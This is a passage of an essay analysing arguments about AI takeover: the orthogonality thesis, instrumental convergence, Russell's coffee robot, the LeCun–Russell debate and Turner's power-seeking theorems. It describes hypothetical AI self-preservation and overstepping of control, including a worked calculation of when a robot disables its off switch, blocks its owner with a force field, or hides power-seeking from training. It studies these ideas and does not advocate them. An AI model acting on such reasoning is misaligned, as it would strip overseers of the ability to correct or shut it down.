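In 2015 Pinker wrote that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself" and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." His definition of intelligence, the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, is close to Bostrom's.

Pinker's claim is slightly weaker than Bostrom's. Pinker claimed only that intelligence and goals are distinct, and distinct things can still always occur together. Hearts and kidneys are different organs, for example, but animals with one generally have the other. Bostrom claimed that the combinations of intelligence and goals can vary. Pinker seems to have believed this too, since his 2018 example of the obliging shmoo depends on it.

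Bostrom's thesis therefore doesn't refute the projection argument. Both men think it is a mistake to expect a machine to want power merely because it is clever. But if intelligence doesn't bring a wish to rule, it doesn't bring kindness, patience or respect for human life either, so readers can't take comfort from premise 1. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that training a very capable system guarantees neither a concern for human welfare nor "an intrinsic aversion to power". Pinker's shmoos and Bostrom's paperclip maximisers, which could be equally clever, both illustrate that goals are independent of intelligence.

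A machine indifferent to humans wouldn't necessarily try to take over. If it cared only about calculating the digits of pi, it might do nothing else. To argue that such a machine could be dangerous, Bostrom needed a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which says that the same instrumental goals, including staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for very different final goals. Premise 1 doesn't conflict with this thesis, which concerns what an agent does once it has a goal, wherever the goal came from.

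### What could exist and what training is likely to produce

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about possibility and doesn't imply any probability that a real system will have bad goals. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that this doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, such as respect for human beings.

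Some readers have taken the orthogonality thesis to show that a hostile superintelligence is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo", in which they defend the modest claim that such a machine could exist and then rely on the much stronger claim that one is likely. The charge is fair wherever someone treats the thesis alone as a reason to expect disaster. Pinker made the opposite mistake when he took the point that a machine need not want power as a reason to expect that it won't.

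Bostrom commented once in the paper on which goals are likely. He thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. That was plausible in 2012, when people usually pictured programmers writing the goal into the code. It is harder to apply to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Their developers have never written down a goal like counting sand, and the training text is full of human values.

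*General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. Its theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent, far too demanding to build, that aims for the most reward in any environment. The paper then argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other machines. This is a stronger claim than that such agents are logically possible, but it still concerns what people could build if they tried.

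Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, provides evidence about what training produces. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that engineers can train a program to excel at collecting almost any reward, including the score in a video game. Some programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, which takes skill but serves no useful purpose. If such a program's goal is roughly its reward, its skill and its goal are independent in something like Bostrom's sense.

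Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether a program could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from any reward at all. If only certain rewards can teach such broad ability, then systems that have it can have only certain goals. He adds that systems trained in other ways may not have final goals in the same sense.

### Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller (not the biologist Müller who co-wrote *Evolvable AI*) and Michael Cannon argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first premise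 is about *general* intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence.

Müller and Cannon then ask whether "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they argue, a mind that greatly exceeded ours in every domain should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, as people can. If it means instrumental intelligence, existing programs already play chess and Go better than any human and threaten nobody, because they process nothing outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about electricity supplies, bank robbery and its opponents' lives. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why its reasoning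 would extend that far but not to its own goals. They imagine an improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but supposedly can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether some things matter more than Go, but it might not conclude that they do. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", the program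 will correctly decide that nothing matters more. If it means something else, such as causing less suffering, the program can agree that other things matter more and keep trying to win at Go, because reducing suffering was never its goal.

Häggström gives a similar account of why such a machine would rarely revise its final goal. If a paperclip maximiser considers protecting ecosystems instead, its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, by which its present goal nearly always wins. He describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the stronger machine's goal, and offers a mountain of paperclips in return. The first machine would then rewrite its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

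I think Häggström's answer works for a machine with one fixed final goal. He grants that people aren't like that. They often don't know what they ultimately want, and they try out different aims until something suits them. If advanced AI systems turn out to have jumbled goals too, they might well reflect and change, as Müller and Cannon expect, though nothing in the process ensures that they would change for the better.

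Pinker could use one side of Müller and Cannon's dilemma. Since he doubts that general intelligence is a single thing, he could say that the only real intelligences are instrumental ones, each limited to its own domain. He can't easily use the other side, on which a general intelligence would reason its way to better goals, because his own definition of intelligence, which agrees with Häggström's, covers only the means of reaching goals. Müller and Cannon offer him only partial reassurance, since they say that highly capable instrumental AI could still do very significant damage and that they might be wrong about the standard argument.

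### Would a clever enough machine discover what is right?

The hope behind the dispute is that questions of right and wrong have correct answers, which a superintelligence would find and follow. Häggström calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order because it requires three disputed doctrines to all be true. Moral realism is the view that objective moral truths exist. What he calls cognitivism is, in the form required here, the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. Internalism is the view that whoever knows them is moved to act on them.

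Each doctrine has respectable support. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. For internalism, 41 percent were in favour and 45 percent favoured its opposite. Dung suspects that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the share who accept the doctrines together is probably smaller than the separate figures suggest.

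Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't protect anyone even if it were true. A strict internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but would say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, only using the words. Likewise, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that its announcement wasn't sincere.

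The objective moral truth might not favour humans, either. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom considered the possibility that the right thing to do is simply to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral machine might then convert all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are poor at that. He suggested a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for humans.

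Häggström doubts the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have disproved it. He admits that his own picture of stable final goals assumes the Tall Order is false, which makes part of his reasoning circular. He concludes that the possibility that it is true lowers the risk from AI without removing it, which seems right to me.

Defending Pinker's conclusion with moral realism would contradict premise 1. If that defense worked, machines would come to want the right things because they were intelligent, so intelligence would bring some goals with it.

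### Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis"

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in mid-2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. His posts from that November express doubts about the case for takeover that do not concern orthogonality. In *Reform AI Alignment*, he compared himself to a Reform Jew among the Orthodox. He took the danger of a deceptive machine seriously but worried at least as much about bad people using powerful AI, and he thought intelligence could achieve only so much without power supplies, machinery and human allies. These doubts are close to Pinker's point about the brain in a vat. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he listed eight approaches to making AI share human aims, one of which was to let it learn good and evil from the world's stories, fables and cartoons.

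In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023, Aaronson said he had only recently realised that he rejected the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version", and that he believed at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He meant that intelligence and good goals tend to go together, though loosely. The name refers to the way statisticians can picture two uncorrelated quantities as lines at right angles, while an angle of 80 degrees corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. He granted that a machine might master all of human moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its devotion to paperclips. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he wrote. "I deny that it's trivial." He thought someone would normally have to work to separate intelligence from good goals.

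His evidence came from human history. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and helped end slavery and emancipate women. He called the Second World War a huge test of the thesis, which the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people.

The war is weak evidence, because a correlation can't be measured in either direction from lists of famous names. Many of the scientists Aaronson lists were refugees whom the Nazis had driven out as Jews, so persecution put them on the Allied side. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists counterexamples, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics and an ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit. Aaronson conceded some exceptions, such as Werner Heisenberg.

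A LessWrong post of April 2023, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, discussed Aaronson's argument, and a commenter there objected that Aaronson had misread the thesis as a stronger claim than it is. The objection is only partly fair, because Aaronson had said he was rejecting the practical version. His argument doesn't refute the thesis as Bostrom wrote it, but it poses more of a problem for the expectation that a superintelligence would probably have alien goals.

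Some evidence about human minds supports the idea that moral and intellectual abilities develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that people learn to notice what is morally relevant and what is factually relevant in connected ways. If machines learn in the same way, removing their moral sensitivity might damage their reasoning. Dung replies that moral sensitivity is an ability that an agent can have without caring to use it.

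Pinker has himself made a case much like Aaronson's. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he credited reason with part of the long decline of violence and suggested that improvements in abstract thinking had improved people's morals. But he added that the reasoners must care about their own well-being and must live among other reasoners who can affect it. Each then has grounds to accept a rule against harming others, since each could be harmed. Logic doesn't guarantee either condition. A superintelligence that had nothing to fear from humans would not meet the second, so Pinker's own account gives little reason to expect that reasoning would improve its morals.

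Aaronson has since moved towards the worriers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, he wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that the least he could do was update his views. He also announced a debate with Soares on the orthogonality thesis, so he evidently still thought it open to dispute.

### Values learned from text

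A more recent objection fits Pinker's conclusion better than any of these. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Pinker that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection. Living things have to maintain themselves, and selection has given them values that serve survival, growth and reproduction. Language models don't maintain themselves and get their goals from their users, so Heylighen finds no motive for them to enslave or exterminate anyone.

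He nevertheless rejects the orthogonality thesis for these models because, he argues, they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from text. He adds that an intelligence without such values couldn't cope with the real world. It would face the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of telling which of countless facts and possible actions are relevant to a situation. People cope because their values direct their attention to what matters.

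The frame problem is a serious objection to a planner that weighs every possible action one by one, but less so to a system that has already learned from human writing what is usually relevant to what. To plan either a hospital or a poisoning, a model may need to know that people dislike being hurt, but that knowledge doesn't determine which it will help with. Dung notes that commercial models also go through reinforcement learning after their training on text, which can push their behaviour away from that text.

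Heylighen's account also creates a difficulty for Pinker. If models pick up human values from human writing, premise 1 doesn't describe the AI systems people use, because those systems get both their skills and something like values from that writing, which includes a great deal by and about ambitious men.

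## Seeking power as a means to other ends

Premise 3 of the projection argument is that takeover scenarios need machines with a drive to dominate. Most of Pinker's critics focus on this premise because they think a machine could seek power without that drive, as a means to another goal. That idea appeared in print more than six years before Pinker's first comment on Edge.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

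The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he warned against assuming that an AI system with a harmless goal will be harmless. He presented the argument at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008 and posted a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He expected advanced systems of any design to try to improve themselves, stop others from altering their goals, protect themselves from harm and gain resources. He defined these "drives" as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he allowed from the start that designers might counteract them.

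Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these things is close to Omohundro's. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to stay in operation even if its designers gave it no interest in its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a later version of itself with a different goal would stop working on this one. Bostrom thought that for software, which can copy itself, keeping the goal mattered more than keeping any particular copy. The other items on his list are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

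Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that people can sometimes resist. He pointed out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill in a tax return, although most people in modern societies have good reason to do it, whatever else they want from life. Pinker's alpha male has an urge to rule, but the machine in Bostrom's argument would seek power because power would help it achieve its other goals.

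Pinker's 2018 version of the argument includes amassing resources among the goals that competitive evolution bundled with human reasoning. Bostrom had already addressed this idea. People do accumulate wealth largely for status, mates and influence, but Bostrom called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a mind outside that competition would take only what it needed to keep running. He argued that matter and energy can serve almost any purpose for someone with the technology to use them. More computers would let a machine think faster and for longer, and more material would let it build backups and defences.

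He also listed exceptions. An agent may find that collecting raw materials isn't worth the effort if it lacks the technology to turn them into something useful, or if rivals already hold everything within reach. Even intelligence is only a means. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

The argument becomes a takeover scenario when the machine's goal has no natural limit and people are in the way. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from a world without people, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". It wouldn't hate anyone, but human beings might threaten it, he noted, and they "certainly constitute physical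 resources".

### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, who had commented alongside Pinker on Edge in 2014, gave the idea its best-known slogan in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes it as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If a robot told to fetch coffee can plan, it can work out that it won't deliver any if somebody switches it off on the way. It therefore has a reason to prevent that, and the reason comes entirely from its task.

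Pinker asks why an intelligent system would want to disable its safeguards. It might do so because a safeguard could stop it from finishing its job. This reason does not depend on rank or rivals, and it would apply equally to a machine with no evolutionary past.

The strength of this reason depends on the numbers. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to a robot, not finishing is worth nothing, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off first. Disabling the switch takes time and effort worth half a point. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it finishes four times in five, so its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the switch, it always finishes and scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. A robot that only maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

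Tampering with the switch and leaving it alone both score 9.5 when the chance of shutdown is 5 percent. Below 5 percent, leaving it alone scores higher. Designers can also subtract points for tampering. At a 20 percent chance of shutdown, a penalty of 1.5 points produces a tie, and any larger penalty makes leaving the switch alone the better option.

| Chance that someone switches the robot off | Value of the task | Penalty for tampering | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it disables the switch |
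|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 2 | 80 | 97.5 |

In general, the robot disables the switch when *p* × *V* > *c* + *k*, where *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* the value of the task, *c* the cost of tampering and *k* the penalty. The inequality supports both sides of the argument. A machine can resist control without a drive for dominance, but whether it does depends on what else its goal contains. If the penalty is large enough, the robot will leave the switch alone, however intelligent it is.

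The last row of the table shows why a penalty may be hard to set. A penalty of 2 is enough when the task is worth 10, but it would have to exceed 19.5 when the task is worth 100. A penalty chosen for small tasks may therefore fail on large ones. It also covers only what the designers thought to call tampering, so it might not stop the robot from talking its owner out of pressing the switch or starting a second robot to finish the job. Punishing bad behaviour during training has a related weakness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that seeking power often leads to rewarded results, so the training could favour discreet forms of it.

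Another remedy is to give the robot 10 points for being switched off as well. Leaving the switch alone would then score 10 whatever happened, and tampering would score only 9.5. But if getting itself switched off were easier than making coffee, the robot would do that instead. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI examined schemes of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

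An alpha male's craving for rank stays with him from one situation to the next, but the robot has a reason to disable the switch only while doing so helps. Designers can therefore remove that reason by changing what the robot stands to gain. A test in which tampering would bring no advantage also gives no evidence of what the robot would do when tampering would help.

### LeCun and Zador against Russell

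In September 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made Pinker's case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article for Scientific American's website. They wrote that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance", and that intelligence doesn't generate that drive "any more than horns do". LeCun linked to the article on Facebook, and the comments became one of the few long debates about the idea among leading AI researchers. A reader copied out the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

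Russell and LeCun had already disagreed about this. LeCun had told the BBC that there would be no Terminator because engineers wouldn't build human drives into robots. Russell told Vanity Fair that this was "simply and mathematically false", since any goal gives a machine a reason to stay in existence.

On Facebook, Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. His agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would interfere. In the inequality above, any chance greater than zero is enough because pressing the button uses no resources and carries no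 penalty.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument and thought it mattered only "in a fantasy world" in which people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave several more specific answers:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, its reason to protect itself is gone and its owner can turn it off.
- Designers would include safeguard terms in the objective from the beginning, and would keep a way of adding more when the machine did something unforeseen.
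- The most intelligent machine would still be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is far cleverer than it is.
- People could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first, and given equal computing power the specialist would win.

Bostrom had anticipated the point about the finished errand. In a footnote, he imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and gathering resources for more checks, because each check makes it slightly more certain. But he added that this would happen only if the agent had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing that mattered to it. If another check raises the chance of success by one in a million on a task worth 10 points, a penalty of more than 0.00001 points for checking is enough to stop it. LeCun's answer works for modest errands that end and carry a small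 penalty for effort, but not for goals that never finish, such as running a power grid or increasing a company's profits.

LeCun returned several times to the ability to correct the objective later. Near the end of the thread, he proposed as common ground that people must be able to update a machine's incentives, because no one can foresee every effect of a fixed set. He suggested that the remaining dispute was over the risk that someone would inadvertently build a powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could change. But on Bostrom's account, this could happen even if designers left the objective changeable, because the machine itself has a reason to prevent the change. LeCun answered that people can physically modify a machine's firmware, but they can do so only if the machine hasn't already taken steps to stop them.

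Zador also questioned whether killing the human would be the best plan. A robot that wasn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, he argued, and an all-powerful one would have countless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that switching off the human was the best plan in the model as he had defined it, and that designers should also want to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador then compared the killer coffee robot to someone who, asked for two numbers that add up to 4, picks 642 and −638. Killing the human is likewise a correct answer, he said, but people find it natural only because killing is one of their own favourite solutions.

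Zador's comparison is fair about killing but less informative about control. The force field harms nobody, but it would prevent the owner from stopping the robot. Even if Zador is right that this would work as well as violence, the robot would still escape human control, which is enough for a takeover.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. If they weren't, he said, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. But instrumental convergence implies only that an agent will seek power where power helps it. An ape that finds its own fruit has little to gain from dominating other apes. Adult male orangutans do fight over females, where they have something to gain.

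Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share human values. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there are too many exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that firms have strong incentives to sell AI before they get it right. Russell said companies already built such machines all the time, citing social media programs that maximise clicks. When LeCun noted that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, Russell took this as proof that the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable because the company had found the mistake and corrected it. Both descriptions are accurate. Facebook could correct the mistake because its program made no plans to resist the correction, whereas instrumental convergence would give a system reason to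 make such plans.

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, thought the debate came down to whether people could close the gap between what they want and what they tell machines to do. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. By this stage nobody in the thread was defending premise 3. LeCun and Zador had begun by claiming that fear of takeover confuses intelligence with dominance, but finished by arguing that competent engineers could handle a danger that doesn't depend on dominance.

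LeCun also objected that no existing system was autonomous in the sense the argument required, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out the task without regard to the objective. This was a fair description of AI in 2019, but companies have since built agents that plan over many steps, and researchers have tested what these agents do when a rule or an off switch would prevent them from completing a task.

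Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed the thread, often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought the discussion could confuse newcomers. In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he argued that the participants should have debated how likely it is, given the world as it is and some uncertainty about an agent's goal, that seeking power is the best plan or that training will produce an agent that seeks it.

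### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) partly answered this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They allowed that Pinker, LeCun, Zador and others may be right that fears of AI takeover come from treating machines like people, but showed that a tendency to seek power can instead come from the structure of an agent's environment.

Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes with finitely many states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They kept the environment the same and asked what optimal policies look like across many different reward functions.

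"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, and that state is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states will take the better one, and the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. The second agent therefore has more power, which fits the ordinary sense of being able to do more things. Money also increases a person's power by this definition, and imprisonment leaves them with little.

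Turner and colleagues' central result concerns which choices are best for "most" goals. In a small example, an agent can end up in one of three places, called Off, Left and Right, and cares only about where it ends up. Assigning the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these places in every possible order gives six reward functions. Off is the best place in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better to stay on. If there were a hundred places to end up besides Off, then Off would be best in only about one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this, in which one set of options is best for at least as many reward functions as another if it contains a copy of the other after the states are relabeled.

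An agent that is switched off usually can't reach any other state, so for most reward functions an optimal agent avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops on one final picture, while a living player can still reach thousands of other arrangements of the board. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most of the reward functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

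The proofs apply only to agents that act optimally and can see the whole state of a finite world, whereas real systems have partial information and rarely act optimally. Some of the results also assume an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. Even in the model, seeking power isn't always the best plan. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues found that a move towards a state with more power was optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the others it was a detour.

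They cautioned that their results do not "*prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They also noted that designers try to pick good reward functions rather than choosing them at random.

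### From what would help to what an agent will do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University examines the step from such results to a prediction of catastrophe. He objects that Bostrom's thesis joins two claims that need separate arguments, that power would help many agents reach their goals and that those agents are likely to pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A prediction of catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Many people want a salary, for example, but few commit robbery to get rich, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

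Thorstad's example of a potential bank robber makes the same point as the coffee robot. The man stays honest because his goals contain the equivalent of a large penalty for robbery. The worked example shows that the choice depends on such penalties, and Thorstad objects that people who predict a takeover haven't shown that advanced AI will lack them. He grants that training can go wrong, but thinks the known failures are far milder than a takeover would require.

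He makes three objections to the theorem. First, he distinguishes avoiding shutdown from seeking to disempower humanity. The theorem supports the claim that an agent would resist shutdown. The usual argument for catastrophe uses that claim to explain why people couldn't stop a machine that already sought control over them, so the claim can't also show that the machine would seek control. Second, he argues that power in the theorem's sense doesn't mean control over people. Even an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to put itself in a strong position to do so.

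Thorstad then changes the model slightly by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most optimal agents would go there and stay. If that were a good prediction of how AI would behave, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would see no real difference between Dreamland and being switched off can no longer use the number of states to predict behaviour.

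This is a strong objection to the count. In the case of Off, Left and Right, staying on is best for four of the six possible goals because the model has one kind of Off and two ways of being on. If the modeller divides Off into a hundred states that differ only in the number of sheep, Off is best for nearly all possible goals, though nothing in the world has changed. But the objection doesn't affect the coffee robot, whose reason to disable its switch comes from a single goal and not from a count of possible goals.

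Thorstad's last objection concerns the shuffling of rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who likes to rob old ladies, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that man. His upbringing and his capacity for moral learning made the first set of values far more likely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do would increase the number of wicked rearrangements without making him any more dangerous. In the same way, training doesn't assign rewards at random, so counting rearrangements is little help in predicting which goals a trained system will have.

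Later theorems partly answer this objection. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that agents be optimal, and showed that similar tendencies arise in any decision-making process that can be redirected towards many goals. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind assumed that a trained agent learns one of the many goals that fit the rewards it received in training. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. Training rules out many goals, so the agent isn't a random one. But training doesn't constrain the agent's goals in the new situation, and the proof still depends on a probability distribution over the remaining goals. Thorstad thinks many of his criticisms also apply to results of this kind.

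The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached similar doubts by asking how much follows from instrumental reasoning alone. His draft *Instrumental Convergence?* introduces a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. If Sia faces a single choice between two known outcomes, an observer has no more reason to expect one than the other. Some general leanings appear when Sia makes a series of choices. In the published version, *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that an agent with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. He found no such leaning towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

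A tendency to keep options open might not give an agent reason to get rid of people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that doing so could reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to deal with. This is reassuring only if the agent has some use for dealing with others. Gallow's work does not refute Bostrom's claim that an agent has reason to protect its goals from change, which bears directly on whether people can correct a machine after they have built it.

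Christian Tarsney, who has also formalised the idea, takes a position between the two camps. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not predict much. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't tell which of its options would give it more power. The claim is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that can get everything has little need to choose the kind of power that suits its goal. This fits the coffee example, in which a weak robot would lose a lot by interfering with its owner and a strong one would lose hardly anything.

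None of these critics defends premise 3. Thorstad and Gallow doubt that machines are likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power, but neither claims that a machine would need an alpha male's psychology to do so. They leave open the possibility of a machine seeking such power without that psychology, which Pinker's premise rules out, and they ask for evidence about real systems' goals.

### Did Pinker ignore the argument?

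Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people worried about AI, often complain that Pinker has debated the subject for years without showing that he knows about instrumental convergence. Some of them admire his books and suppose that nobody has shown him a good introduction.

The complaint is too strong as a description of what Pinker has written. His 2015 essay replied to the worry about a machine "commandeering energy", and gaining energy is a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal. By 2019, when he addressed the fear that AI might subjugate people by accident, he plainly knew that some people's worries about AI don't depend on it having a lust for power.

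But Pinker's example of energy differs somewhat from the argument his critics make. He described commandeering energy as one of the goals "programmed into" the system, with human safety as another, and he feared that a machine would pursue one of its assigned goals at the expense of the rest. In Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, nobody programs the machine to seek energy. It works out that energy would help with the goal it has, which may be as dull as fetching coffee. Engineers can read through a list of programmed goals and correct the balance between them, but that list won't include goals the machine later adopts on its own.

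The energy-hungry machine in Pinker's essay has a motive to disable any safeguard that limits how much energy it can take, because it would do better without one. This answers Pinker's own question, but he didn't make the connection. He also overlooks this kind of motive when he assures readers that people would be holding the screwdriver throughout. A system that plans ahead to reach its goal has a reason to avoid the screwdriver, because people would use it to change the goal.

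Pinker could have given better replies. He could have argued, as LeCun did, that engineers will put safeguards into the objective itself as well as around the machine. He could have argued, as Thorstad does, that an agent with many values won't sacrifice the rest for one, or that the systems of 2015 did no planning of the relevant kind. Each reply accepts that a machine could resist its makers without any drive to dominate, but gives a reason to think it won't. Someone who relies on these replies has given up premise 3 and is defending Pinker's separate claims that builders will be careful and that intelligent machines will balance their goals sensibly.

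## The machine that takes its goal too literally: Pinker and Stuart Russell

From the Edge discussion of 2014 to a joint podcast in 2020, Pinker and Stuart Russell argued about goal misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that leaves out something its makers care about. Their disagreement centred on Pinker's claims that builders will be careful and that a clever machine will balance its goals sensibly.

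The oldest example is King Midas, who asked the god Dionysus to turn everything he touched into gold. Dionysus granted the wish literally, and Midas found that he couldn't eat. In Ovid's version, the god lets him wash the gift away in a river. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser involves the same mistake, but with no way to undo it. Its makers want paperclips and also want to go on living, but they put only the paperclips into the objective. The machine isn't hostile to them, but it uses their atoms because its objective gives it no reason to leave them alone.

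Neither story involves a lust for power, so Pinker needed a separate answer to them.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

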